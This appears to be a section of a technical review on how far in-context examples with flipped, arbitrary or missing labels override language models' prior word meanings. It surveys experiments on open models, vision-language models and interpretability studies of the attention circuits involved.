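Many people run open models far smaller than PaLM-540B. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight of these, with 1 to 12 billion weights, on eight classification datasets. The prompts had one, two, four or eight examples, and Krishna Kumar concluded that models of this size can't learn flipped labels from a few examples.

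The main evidence is a measure called the *semantic override rate*, which is meant to capture how often a model applies the flipped rule correctly:

override rate = P(answer = usual label and answer = flipped label)

The override rate was exactly zero for every model and dataset because an answer had to match both the usual label and the flipped one to count. For a happy review, the usual label is "positive" and the flipped label is "negative", so no single answer can match both. Even a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would have a rate of zero, so the result doesn't show what the models learned.

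The study's accuracy figures are much more useful. On a two-way task, every answer that is wrong by the usual meaning matches the flipped label, so an accuracy of 40% means the model followed the flipped rule 60% of the time. These are the results for SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews:

| Model | Eight natural examples | One flipped | Two flipped | Four flipped | Eight flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
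| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8% | 87.3% | 87.0% | 80.7% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-3-1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 66.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
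| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |

After eight flipped examples, the base version of Llama, with 8 billion weights, followed the flipped rule on 62.6% of the reviews, a partial success. The largest GPT-3, with more than twenty times as many weights, only reached the level of guessing in Lu and colleagues' tests. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of tasks. But Krishna Kumar's test was harder in some ways. It gave a quarter as many examples and told the model to classify the sentiment of the review, which supports the usual meaning of the labels. Newer small models train on far more text than GPT-3 did, so the number of weights is a poor guide to ability across model generations.

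Most of the other models scored between their usual accuracy and 50%. A score near 50% is easy to misread because a model can get it by following the flipped rule half the time, by guessing, or by answering "negative" to everything. In the last case, the model contradicts its prior on every happy review, but it hasn't learned that the labels are reversed, or it would also call the unhappy reviews "positive".

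Tasks with more than two labels make the difference visible, because an answer can be wrong under both rules. For a set of news articles, Krishna Kumar moved each label one place round a cycle, so that world news became "sports", sports became "business", and so on. For two sets of natural language inference questions, SNLI and MNLI, the three labels moved round in the same way. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave these answers after eight examples:

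| Dataset | Usual label | Label the examples call for | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (four labels) | 43.9% | 20.8% | 35.3% |
| SNLI (three labels) | 53.9% | 23.8% | 22.3% |
| MNLI (three labels) | 58.9% | 27.0% | 14.1% |

On the news articles, the examples halved the model's accuracy from the 85.6% it reached with natural labels. But the model gave the label the examples called for less often than it would have by guessing. The examples weakened the prior but did not replace it with a new rule. Eight examples show each of the four topics only about twice, which may have been too little evidence to learn a cycle of four labels.

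The result was different for hate speech, where four of the eight models scored below 50% after eight flipped examples. One of them, the 1-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, scored 73.0% with natural labels and 35.9% with flipped ones. Three of the four had scored below 42% with no examples, so their priors were of little use on this task and probably easier to override. The effect may be partly due to one label being more common than the other, as may also be the case in Yoo and colleagues' hate speech results.

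### More examples

In the table of film reviews, accuracy was still falling at eight examples, where the test ended. The base Llama's accuracy dropped 29 points between the fourth example and the eighth, which is consistent with the steep middle of an S-shaped curve. An experiment that stops at eight examples can't show that a small model never learns the flipped rule. Bigelow and colleagues used prompts with up to 128 examples and found that the tuned Llama-3.1-8B could learn rotated labels for financial news, although it needed many more examples than it needed to take on a character.

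More examples don't always get a model to follow the new rule, however. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, flipped the answers to Navigate, a puzzle in which the model has to say whether a list of steps and turns leads back to the starting point. In the flipped version, the right answer is "No" if it does and "Yes" if it doesn't. Gemma-2 27B struggled badly with this version when the examples were only in the prompt, even with up to 150 of them.

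This model is more than three times the size of the Llama that handled rotated labels, so size can't explain the difference, but the difficulty of the puzzle may. A flipped label is evidence of a flipped rule only if the model can predict the usual answer. To extend the earlier invented example, suppose a model assigns 95% probability to its answer for each film review but only 65% to its answer for each route. A flipped label on a review still multiplies the odds in favour of the flipped rule by 19, but one on a route multiplies them by only 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.9. With the same prior odds of 999 to 1 against it, the flipped rule becomes the more probable one at the 3rd review but only at the 12th route. If evidence instead grows with the square root of the number of examples, this takes 6 reviews or 125 routes.

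Bornschein and colleagues found the same limit on tasks with ordinary labels. Across 23 difficult reasoning tasks, Gemma-2 27B averaged 64.6% with 30 examples available for its prompts and 64.2% with usually 150. In another task, models read 20 binary digits and had to keep track of the parity by writing "Even" or "Odd" for each digit. Neither of the two models tested could reliably infer and apply this simple rule from examples alone. Gemma-2 27B barely reached 2% accuracy with 300 examples in the prompt, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger model from Google, got about 20% with 100.

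Eight flipped examples were enough for one model to follow the flipped rule on film reviews more often than not, but many more examples were not enough for another model on the route puzzle. Examples take effect fastest when the model already distinguishes the inputs well and only has to change their labels.

### Training after the base stage

In Lu and colleagues' results, instruction tuning made models better at learning arbitrary labels but worse at following flipped ones. The improvement on arbitrary labels was largest for small models. Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 percentage points and came close to PaLM-62B. When every label was flipped, the PaLM models' accuracy fell as low as 31%, but no Flan-PaLM model scored significantly below guessing.

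The tuning data may explain this. Google trained Flan-PaLM on a large collection of tasks written as instructions, some with examples, and with answers in natural language. In such data, a label like "positive" always has its usual meaning. Tuning can therefore make a model better at using examples but also strengthen its prior that "positive" does not mean "negative".

This may be true of Flan-PaLM's tuning but not of instruction tuning in general. Text-davinci-002, which followed flipped labels best in the whole study, was also instruction-tuned, so a tuned model can follow flipped labels. Lu and colleagues had good reason not to compare the InstructGPT models with GPT-3, since they couldn't tell whether instruction tuning was the only difference between them.

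The effect is smaller in Krishna Kumar's figures for the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over the eight datasets, the base model scored 79.7% with eight natural examples and the tuned model scored 79.3%. With eight flipped examples, they scored 47.2% and 52.8%. The tuned model kept closer to the labels' usual meanings by only 5.6 points, and on two of the datasets it moved further from them than the base model did.

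If tuning on natural labels strengthens the prior, tuning on arbitrary labels might weaken it. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tried this on Flan-PaLM. The method, *symbol tuning*, works as follows:

1. Take 22 ordinary classification datasets, such as sentiment and natural language inference.
2. Replace each dataset's labels with arbitrary numbers, words or strings of characters, chosen at random from about 30,000.
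3. Build prompts with between 2 and 10 examples per label and no instructions.
4. Fine-tune the model to give the right symbol.

Only the examples in such a prompt identify the task, so the model has to use them. Wei and colleagues then tested the models on 11 datasets that neither round of tuning had included, with four examples per label. Guessing would score 42.4% on average. In the flipped-label tests, they reversed the labels in both the examples and the answer key, so a higher score means the model followed the flipped rule more often.

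| Model | Natural labels with instructions | Arbitrary labels, no instructions | Gain with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 63.9% → 57.6% | 44.2% → 52.8% | 26.5 points |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 74.3% → 75.5% | 50.5% → 60.3% | 33.7 points |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 82.2% → 84.4% | 58.1% → 63.6% | 34.0 points |

Symbol tuning produced large gains on flipped labels, even though its training prompts contained none. Wei and colleagues say this restored an ability that instruction tuning had removed, since the symbol-tuned models did about as well on flipped labels as the original PaLM models or better. But Flan-PaLM had started far below random guessing, and on average the gains only brought it up to about that level. On three of the datasets, the models did much better than guessing and had clearly learned the flipped rule. On the rest, symbol tuning seems mainly to have weakened the prior,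 though a test with only eight examples gives a model little opportunity to do more.

Symbol tuning also made the smallest model less accurate on ordinary tasks, by 6.3 points with natural labels and instructions and 7.3 without instructions. Wei and colleagues suggest that this model overfitted, so that the tuning replaced some of its prior knowledge. The two larger sizes improved slightly, so symbol tuning doesn't always cause this loss. It also raised scores on puzzles about lists of numbers, by 18.2 points for the 8-billion-weight model and 3.6 for the largest, although the training data contained only language tasks. This suggests that symbol tuning improves learning from examples in general, rather than only making models rely less on labels.

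Someone who needs one particular flipped rule can also train the model on it directly. Bornschein and colleagues compared three ways of using the same examples of the flipped Navigate puzzle: putting them in the prompt, fine-tuning the model on them one at a time, and fine-tuning it on prompts that contained other examples, then supplying examples again at test time. Both kinds of fine-tuning did much better than prompting alone, and combining fine-tuning with examples in the prompt did best.

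With fewer than ten examples, the model fine-tuned on single puzzles scored close to random guessing. The models that read examples in the prompt scored lower because they gave the usual answers to the puzzles, which the flipped answer key counted as wrong. They could already solve the puzzles and only had to learn the reversal.

Bornschein and colleagues also added to the training examples and test prompts a warning that every answer was flipped and that the model should reply with the opposite of what it thought was right. Both kinds of fine-tuning improved considerably. The researchers don't report the warning's effect on a model without fine-tuning, which most people who write prompts would want to know. It would probably help there too, because a clear statement makes the flipped rule much more likely before the first example.

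### Animals with the wrong number of legs

Flipped labels change what a word means, but the prior can also conflict with the input when words keep their usual meanings and the input shows something unusual. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, using models that read images as well as text. When asked how many legs are visible in a picture of a three-legged peacock, these models often answer "2".

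The study has five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and saying where one object is in relation to another. Wang and colleagues used 650 ordinary pictures and 510 altered ones, in which the usual answer is wrong, all made with Google's Gemini. Two people checked each picture without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept it only if both gave that answer. They rejected 426 of the original 936 altered pictures, many because the legs were hard to count or the direction was ambiguous.

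Each prompt contained up to 32 example pictures with questions and correct answers. The examples included both ordinary and altered pictures and covered the possible answers as evenly as they could be. If the model learned only the reply format from them, its accuracy should rise about equally on ordinary and altered pictures.

With 16 examples, the largest version of Qwen3-VL, which has 235 billion weights, gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The version with 32 billion weights gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The gains for individual tasks don't quite average to these totals, but at both sizes every task improved more on altered pictures. The versions with 4 and 8 billion weights gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on altered pictures.

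Leg counting had the strongest prior. Without examples, Qwen3-VL 32B gave the right number for only 4.2% of the altered animals, and 16 examples raised this to 35.8%. Gemma-4 31B, a Google model from 2026, went from 21.3% to 70.1%. Accuracy on ordinary animals fell by about 7 points in both of the larger Qwen models, so examples that include altered animals can also make a model miscount ordinary ones.

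Wang and colleagues varied the examples to find out which part of them helped. These are the scores of Qwen3-VL 32B on leg counting, for ordinary and altered pictures together:

| 16 examples of | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no examples) | 32.1% |
| Counting legs on animals | 54.4% |
| Counting flat shapes | 43.5% |
| Naming the colours of animals | 34.6% |
| Naming the shapes of traffic signs | 25.2% |
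| Counting legs, with blank images | 28.4% |

Examples of counting flat shapes helped about half as much as examples of counting legs, even though the shape pictures contained no animals. Examples that showed animals but involved no counting helped little. The examples therefore helped mostly by showing that the answer had to come from counting what was in the picture.

The model must already have had some ability to count legs from the image, but it had been relying on the kind of animal shown, such as a peacock. In another test, the researchers found the parts of the image representation that encode the kind of animal and blocked the model from using them when it answered. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy on leg counting rose from 32.1% to 46.3%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts lowered it to 28.2%.

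Examples also helped counter a prior stated in the prompt. Wang and colleagues added a sentence before the question that gave the animal's typical number of legs. Without examples, this lowered accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%, but 16 examples still added 22.1 points, slightly more than the 20.7 points without the sentence.

Examples did not reliably help where the model's counting ability was weak. Wang and colleagues asked the model to count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, a task with no misleading prior. Examples improved its accuracy on some numbers and reduced it on others, including 10 and 15. They also helped less with altered animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer.

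This is task recognition. The model can answer in two ways, by recalling what peacocks are like or by looking at the picture, and the examples make the second more probable. This shift is easier than learning that "positive" means "negative", so the study doesn't show how well its models would follow flipped labels. The direction task is also weaker evidence than the others. Its answer was "up" or "down" for all the altered pictures and none of the ordinary ones, so the examples may have helped just by showing the model that these answers were possible.

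### Why size can work in both directions

Puzzlingly, a model's size seems to strengthen the prior's influence in one of these results and weaken it in the other. Larger models did worse at treating π as 462 in McKenzie and colleagues' contest, because they tended to go back to the usual value, but they did better at using "positive" to mean "negative" in Lu and colleagues' tests.

Both can be true if a model's size affects two terms in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, b + γN^(1−α). A larger model may have a more negative b (the log of the prior odds), because it has learned the usual meanings more firmly, and a larger γ (the weight of the first example), because it learns more from each example. The change in b matters most when there are few examples or none, and the change in γ outweighs it as examples accumulate.

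The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate this. The small model has b = −4 and γ = 0.5, the large one has b = −8 and γ = 2, and α is ½ for both.

| Flipped examples | Probability of the flipped rule, small model | Probability of the flipped rule, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| 16 | 11.9% | 50% |
| 32 | 23.7% | 96.5% |
| 64 | 50% | 99.97% |

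With up to seven examples, the large model stays closer to its prior than the smaller model does, but with eight or more it follows the examples more. Testing both models with four examples would therefore suggest that size makes a prior harder to override, while testing them with 32 would suggest the opposite.

The tests fit this pattern. Larger models did worse on the π questions, which came with a redefinition but no examples, and better in the tests by Lu and colleagues, which used 32 examples on binary tasks. Krishna Kumar used at most eight examples, and the three Gemma 3 models showed no clear trend with size on film reviews, where the middle-sized one stayed closest to its prior.

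We might also expect γ to grow with model size. Larger models are usually better at the underlying task, so they assign a higher probability to the usual label, and a flipped label is stronger evidence for them. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave 32 simple pictures with shuffled answers to Qwen3-VL models. The smallest, with 2 billion weights, scored 63.4%, compared with 63.7% without examples, while the largest fell from 81.1% to 57.5%. The largest model was using the link between picture and answer, so shuffling the answers lowered its score more.

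This explanation is still a guess, because none of these studies measured b and γ for the same flipped task across several sizes of one model family. A simple way to test it would be to flip the labels on a task that every model in one family can do, then record the models' answers at each number of examples from zero to a few hundred. If the explanation is right, the curves for small and large models should cross.

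These flipped-label tests also used models released between 2020 and early 2025. Today's leading models are better at most tasks and can reason before they answer, so they may need fewer examples than these figures suggest. But their priors may also be stronger, and reasoning didn't consistently help with the altered pictures. It didn't help Qwen3-VL at either size tested, and it helped only the smaller version of Gemma 4.

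### The conditions side by side

The ratings in the last column reflect how many models and tasks support each effect, and whether another explanation remains.

| Condition | Effect on how far examples override the prior | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, many examples | Stronger override of flipped labels and better learning of arbitrary ones | Strong within families of models from before 2024; weak across generations, since a newer 8-billion-weight model can do better than GPT-3 |
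| Larger model, no examples | Weaker override; the model returns to familiar answers more often | Moderate; some of the small models may have been right by accident |
| More examples | Stronger override, often after a slow start | Strong up to about 32 examples; mixed beyond that, depending on the task |
| Arbitrary labels instead of flipped ones | Easier to learn | Strong; it held for nearly all the models and tasks that Lu and colleagues compared |
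| Instruction tuning on natural labels | Weaker override of flipped labels, but better learning of arbitrary ones | Moderate; clear for Flan-PaLM and slight for Llama-3.1-8B, with text-davinci-002 as a counterexample |
| Symbol tuning | Stronger override, on average up to about the level of guessing | Moderate; large gains at three sizes, but from one study of one model family |
| Fine-tuning on the flipped examples | Much stronger override than the same examples in a prompt | Weak to moderate; mainly one puzzle and one model |
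| A written warning that answers are flipped | Stronger override when combined with fine-tuning | Weak; one puzzle, with no result for prompting alone |
| Correct examples that point to evidence in a picture | Stronger override, mostly in models with 27 billion weights or more | Moderate to strong; five model families, with a flaw in one of the five tasks |
| Weak ability at the underlying task | Weaker override, even with many examples | Moderate; counting, parity and route puzzles all fit, but few studies varied ability directly |

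## How the network settles a conflict between word meaning and examples

Researchers have looked inside the network to see whether examples with flipped labels erase a word's usual meaning or only outweigh it. The output alone doesn't show which, because the model could answer "negative" for a happy review in either case.

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, a *vector*, for every token in the prompt and updates it in a series of layers. Each layer has *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and an *MLP*, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the network turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

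Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced this computation in three base models with 3 to 4 billion weights: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their prompts consist of lines like "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar" and end with a new sentence and an arrow. They score each answer by its *margin*:

margin = log p(right label) − log p(other label)

The right label is the one consistent with the examples. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. At 0 nats the two labels are equally likely, and at 2 nats the right label is about seven times as likely as the other.

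### Activation patching

A head can carry information that has no effect on the answer, so it isn't enough to see what each head contains. *Activation patching* tests for an effect:

1. Write two prompts that match token for token except in one place. For example, "foo" follows a compliment in one and a complaint in the other.
2. Run the model on the second prompt and save its internal values.
3. Run the model on the first prompt, but replace the values in a few chosen heads or positions with the saved ones.
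4. Measure how far the margin moves towards its value for the second prompt.

If patching a group of heads moves the margin 60% of the way, those heads account for about 60% of the effect of the change. Gao and Gao also removed heads by replacing their output with its average, and compared each chosen set with the same number of random heads from the same layers.

Patches are informative only if they don't cover too much of the network. When Gao and Gao swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, Qwen's margin fell by 7.18 nats. Patching everything that other positions read from the label tokens, at every layer, reproduced the whole fall. But Gao and Gao prove that this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the two prompts differ only at those tokens.

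### From the examples to the answer

An attention head computes a *query* at the current position and a *key* and a *value* at each position it can read. It gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query, then copies their values in proportion to the weights. In the foo and bar prompts, the steps are roughly these:

1. About 20 heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence (complaint or compliment, say) into the vector of the label that follows it. The vector at "bar" then holds a record of both the label and the kind of sentence it followed.
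2. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect whether any label has appeared twice. Their output contributes to a signal at the final arrow, which Gao and Gao call the *gate*.
3. If the gate is open, about 90 heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with the records and copy the labels that match. Gao and Gao call these heads *readers*.
4. The readers favour recent examples. About two dozen other heads, the *brakes*, correct for this by lowering the probability of whichever label came last.

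These are some of the effects in Qwen3-4B. The rows use different sets of prompts, so each effect is best compared with its own control.

| Change | Effect on the margin | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class | −2.87 nats | +0.08 for a different sentence of the same class |
| Remove 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 for 20 random heads |
| Remove 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 for 24 random heads |

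Patching the eight most selective reader heads showed that the class and the label are separate parts of the record, and that these heads find a record by its class and copy its label. When the sentence was changed, patching the keys lowered the margin by 0.55 nats, while patching the values raised it slightly. When the labels were swapped, patching the values lowered the margin by 2.16 nats, while patching the keys raised it by 0.56.

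No single reader matters much. Removing the most important one caused a loss of only 0.09 nats, and no head in Qwen directly added more than 0.2 nats to the answer. When Gao and Gao changed the class of an example's sentence and patched in the output of 20 readers, those readers accounted for about 60% of the effect in Qwen, all of it in SmolLM3 and about half in Llama.

The gate exists because a head's attention weights must add up to one. A reader with nothing to copy still has to put its weight somewhere, and in these models it goes to the first token of the prompt. Let n be the number of matching labels, N the number of all labels, L the strength of a match and c the combined pull of the first token and other text. The share of attention on matching labels is then

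share = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + c)

The gate acts mainly by lowering c. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. The gate is much weaker in Llama, which still gave a label on 67% of prompts where no label had repeated, compared with 10% for Qwen.

Gao and Gao found a likely reason for the gate by training very small transformers from scratch. No gate appeared when the examples always predicted the answer, but one appeared in all four networks that learned the task from data in which unrepeated labels did not help predict the answer. Ordinary web text probably has a similar effect, since an arrow followed by a word rarely starts a labeling task.

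### How far the circuit has been tested

Gao and Gao tested whether the heads they had identified were enough by replacing the output of all the others at the final arrow. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of Qwen's margin. A larger set of 189 did better than the intact model, because many of the heads left out had been reducing the margin. But 189 is about a sixth of all the heads in Qwen. The test also left every earlier position intact, so it provides little evidence about how the records form.

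The attention formula also failed on longer prompts. With constants fitted to 12 examples, it overestimated the attention on matching labels for more than 90% of heads on prompts with 18. One strong reader head put 18% of its attention on matching labels when there were six and 19% when there were nine. Adding examples mostly spread the same amount of attention over more labels. This might help explain why later examples carry less weight in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, though nobody has tested the connection.

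The lookup also works only if the network already represents the class. For instance, none of the models learned to label words by whether they had an even number of letters, however many examples the prompt contained. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class into the label tokens and the arrow by hand, accuracy on such tasks rose from 50% to 71%. This fits the earlier finding that examples work poorly when a model is weak at the underlying task, as with Bornschein and colleagues' parity puzzle.

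Other studies support the outline. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* had already described how the network encodes each input and combines it with its label. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) used similar causal tests and found a two-step route in Gemma-2 2B. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, traced a three-stage circuit for abstract rules in three model families and found that it was already working before the models became accurate. None of these studies confirms the gate or the brakes. Gao and Gao's paper is a recent preprint that still needs independent replication, and its account covers two-way choices between short sentences, with at most 12 examples.

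### Labels that already mean something

To set the prior against the examples, Gao and Gao used ordinary words as labels, such as "animal" and "food" for sentences about animals and food, then swapped them. Each list of 12 examples appeared in both versions, which allowed them to split the margin into two parts:

- R = (natural margin + flipped margin) / 2, the part that follows the examples
- P = (natural margin − flipped margin) / 2, the part that follows word meaning

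The margin is R + P with natural labels and R − P with flipped labels, where R is the effect of the examples and P is the effect of the labels' usual meaning. In Qwen3-4B the two margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, so R was about 2.9 and P about 2.5. With flipped labels, the usual meaning still had almost as large an effect as the examples, in the opposite direction.

Gao and Gao conclude that the same circuit carries R, with some extra readers for ordinary words, while P lies outside it. The evidence that the circuit carries R is good. When they kept only the 189 heads in Qwen, R fell by 0.16 nats, compared with 2.89 when they kept a random set of the same size.

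The evidence about P is weaker. Removing most of the MLPs reduced the margin by 3.8 nats with natural labels and only 1.1 with arbitrary ones. But Qwen3-4B's margin started at 5.40 with natural labels and 1.62 with arbitrary ones, so both reductions are about 70%.

Their results for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B raise a further doubt. P was 6.75 nats there, and it remained when they kept only the 189 heads but fell by 5.98 nats when they kept a random set instead. So word meaning seems to depend on at least some heads in the circuit, though it may well bypass the lookup of labels in the examples. A likely reason is that the 189 heads include those that move the class of the new sentence to the arrow. The network needs that class whether it then looks up a label in the examples or relies on what the label means.

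### The balance at four sizes

Gao and Gao repeated the measurement on four base models from the Qwen3 family, again with 12 examples. All figures are in nats.

| | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with natural labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin with flipped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| R, follows the examples | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
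| P, follows word meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Total effect of removing readers one at a time | −2.08 | −2.60 | −4.69 | −5.94 |
| Total rise in P from removing brakes on word meaning one at a time | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

The smallest model was evenly split on flipped labels. In the largest model, the label that matched the examples was nearly three times as likely as the other at the average margin. Word meaning also had more influence in the larger models, but the influence of the examples grew faster.

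This supports the idea that larger models have both a stronger prior and a stronger response to examples, which is half of the explanation suggested earlier for why larger models can seem either more or less influenced by examples. The other half, that larger models stay closer to their priors when given only a few examples, remains untested because every prompt had 12.

Jerry Wei and colleagues, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that only large models could follow flipped labels. In this family, that ability doesn't seem to require a new component, since readers, brakes and a working gate were present at all four sizes. Gao and Gao say that only the brakes on word meaning rise in step with the flipped-label margin. But the readers' total effect also rises with each increase in size, so four models aren't enough to show which matters more. The totals are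 also harder to compare because Gao and Gao screened 640 heads in each of the two larger models but only 288 in each of the smaller ones.

Instruction tuning increased both R and P but hardly changed their ratio. In the tuned Qwen3-4B, each was more than two and a half times as large as in the base model, and P was 92% of R instead of 88%. This small shift in the ratio is closer to the slight effect of tuning in Krishna Kumar's figures for Llama than to the large effect Jerry Wei and colleagues saw in Flan-PaLM.

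### Where wrong labels take effect

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied at what depth in the network wrong labels start to change the answer. They gave 11 models up to 40 examples from 14 classification datasets. In the misleading prompts, each class consistently had another class's label. To read the network's answer partway through, they used the *logit lens*, which converts the vector after an intermediate layer into probabilities as if that layer were the last.

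In the early layers, correct and wrong examples led to about the same accuracy. Then the two separated sharply, at nearly the same depth for every dataset. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. With wrong labels, accuracy fell from there on, so leaving out the later layers improved it:

| Model | Wrong labels, all layers | Wrong labels, late layers removed | Correct labels, all layers | Correct labels, late layers removed |
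|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The gain is large for GPT-J but small for the other two. In GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads worked as well as removing whole layers, while removing only the late MLPs made almost no difference.

Halawi and colleagues then looked for late heads that, much like Gao and Gao's readers, attend to the labels of earlier inputs of the same class. They used a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals to pick the five strongest in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads. On the 14 real datasets, removing them closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with wrong ones, with little loss of accuracy when the labels were correct. When only half the labels were wrong, removing the heads closed about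 15% of the gap.

The term "overthinking" for the decline in accuracy in the late layers makes sense if the wrong labels are mistakes. But if a user has flipped the labels on purpose, the earlier answer is wrong and the late layers are correctly following the examples.

The earlier answer appears to come from word meaning. When the labels of film reviews were reversed, stopping the network before its final layer gave better than random accuracy with the labels "Positive" and "Negative", but not with "A" and "B". The two studies partly disagree on timing. Gao and Gao place the influence of word meaning in the late layers, while Halawi and colleagues could read the usual answer before the wrong labels took effect. Their different models and methods may explain the disagreement.

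### Days of the week in a new order

A word's meaning also includes its relations to other words, and examples can contradict those too. In language models, the vectors for the days of the week form a circle in calendar order. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations"), arranged the days in a random new circle and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of neighbouring pairs from it. Given a day, the model had to predict one of its new neighbours.

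They examined the vectors with *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most and ranks them. The old circle stayed in the two strongest directions, and the new one appeared in the third and fourth. To check this, they added up the squared distances between the vectors of days that were neighbours in the new order:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average vector for day i. As the prompt grew longer, E fell in the third and fourth directions, which means the new neighbours moved closer together there.

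The model's answers changed much more than this ranking might suggest. At first it predicted days that were neighbours in the calendar, but those predictions soon became less common, and with enough pairs it mostly followed the new order. The strongest directions in a representation therefore don't have to determine the answer. When Park and colleagues used unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand", which have no established order, the new arrangement occupied the two strongest directions.

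It is less clear that the new circle *causes* the new answers. Park and colleagues tested this only with unrelated words. In a ring of such words, they moved one word's vector along the two strongest directions to another word's position. The model's top prediction then fit the new position 61% of the time, up from 20% without the move. They call the causal link incomplete. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) adds that models often can't use such arrangements flexibly once they have formed.

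*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. If "Friday" followed "Monday" earlier in the prompt, a model can predict "Friday" the next time it reads "Monday". Every pair in the prompt consists of neighbours in the new order, so copying gives valid answers without any map of that order. Removing the heads that do this copying made the model much worse at the task.

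*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, by the blogger jackransome, compares the two explanations using a grid of 16 unrelated words. The score is the total probability Llama-3.1-8B gave to valid neighbours, and chance is 18.8%.

| What was removed | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% |
| Three random directions | 89.7% |
| Three directions that held the grid | 69.5% |
| 32 copying heads | 28% |
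| 32 copying heads and the grid directions | 20% |

Copying heads account for most of the performance, but the grid directions also matter. This result comes from one layout of one set of words. It could differ for the days of the week, because the model could still rely on their calendar order.

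## What examples leave unsaid and what they wrongly exclude

Correct examples can still mislead a model. If all four reviews in a prompt happen to be complaints, the model may infer that the answer is always "negative", which the user never meant. If every happy customer in another prompt's reviews also praises a dish, the examples don't show whether the label depends on the customer's mood or on the food, so the choice depends on the model's prior.

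### Answers that no example shows

Min and colleagues found that random labels do little harm when they come from the task's usual answers. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested what happens when some of those answers never appear. In the main test, eight examples pair a description with an animal, such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog". One version of the prompt uses "dog" and "cat" equally often. In another, all eight labels are "cat", and the model must then identify a dog. These are the percentages of dogs that six base models got right:

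| Model | Both labels in the examples | Only "cat" in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 56% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70% | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 0% |

Three of the models also judged sentiment, temperature and size, with similar results.

The table covers only dogs, so a user would see less damage than it suggests. A model that always answers "cat" gets every cat right and would score about 50% on an even mixture of cats and dogs. Several of the smaller models did little better than guessing when they saw both labels, but Qwen3-8B did well with both labels and still fell to zero on dogs.

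Liu then used nonsense labels. When every example had the same nonsense word as its label, four models gave that word more than 92% of the probability. When the labels were a mixture of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", the five together got 42% to 67%, and "dog" got less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that a model treats the labels it has seen as a complete list of possible answers. Liu argues that this contradicts Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account, because no coherent task has such labels, so a Bayesian learner would learn nothing from them and return to sensible answers.

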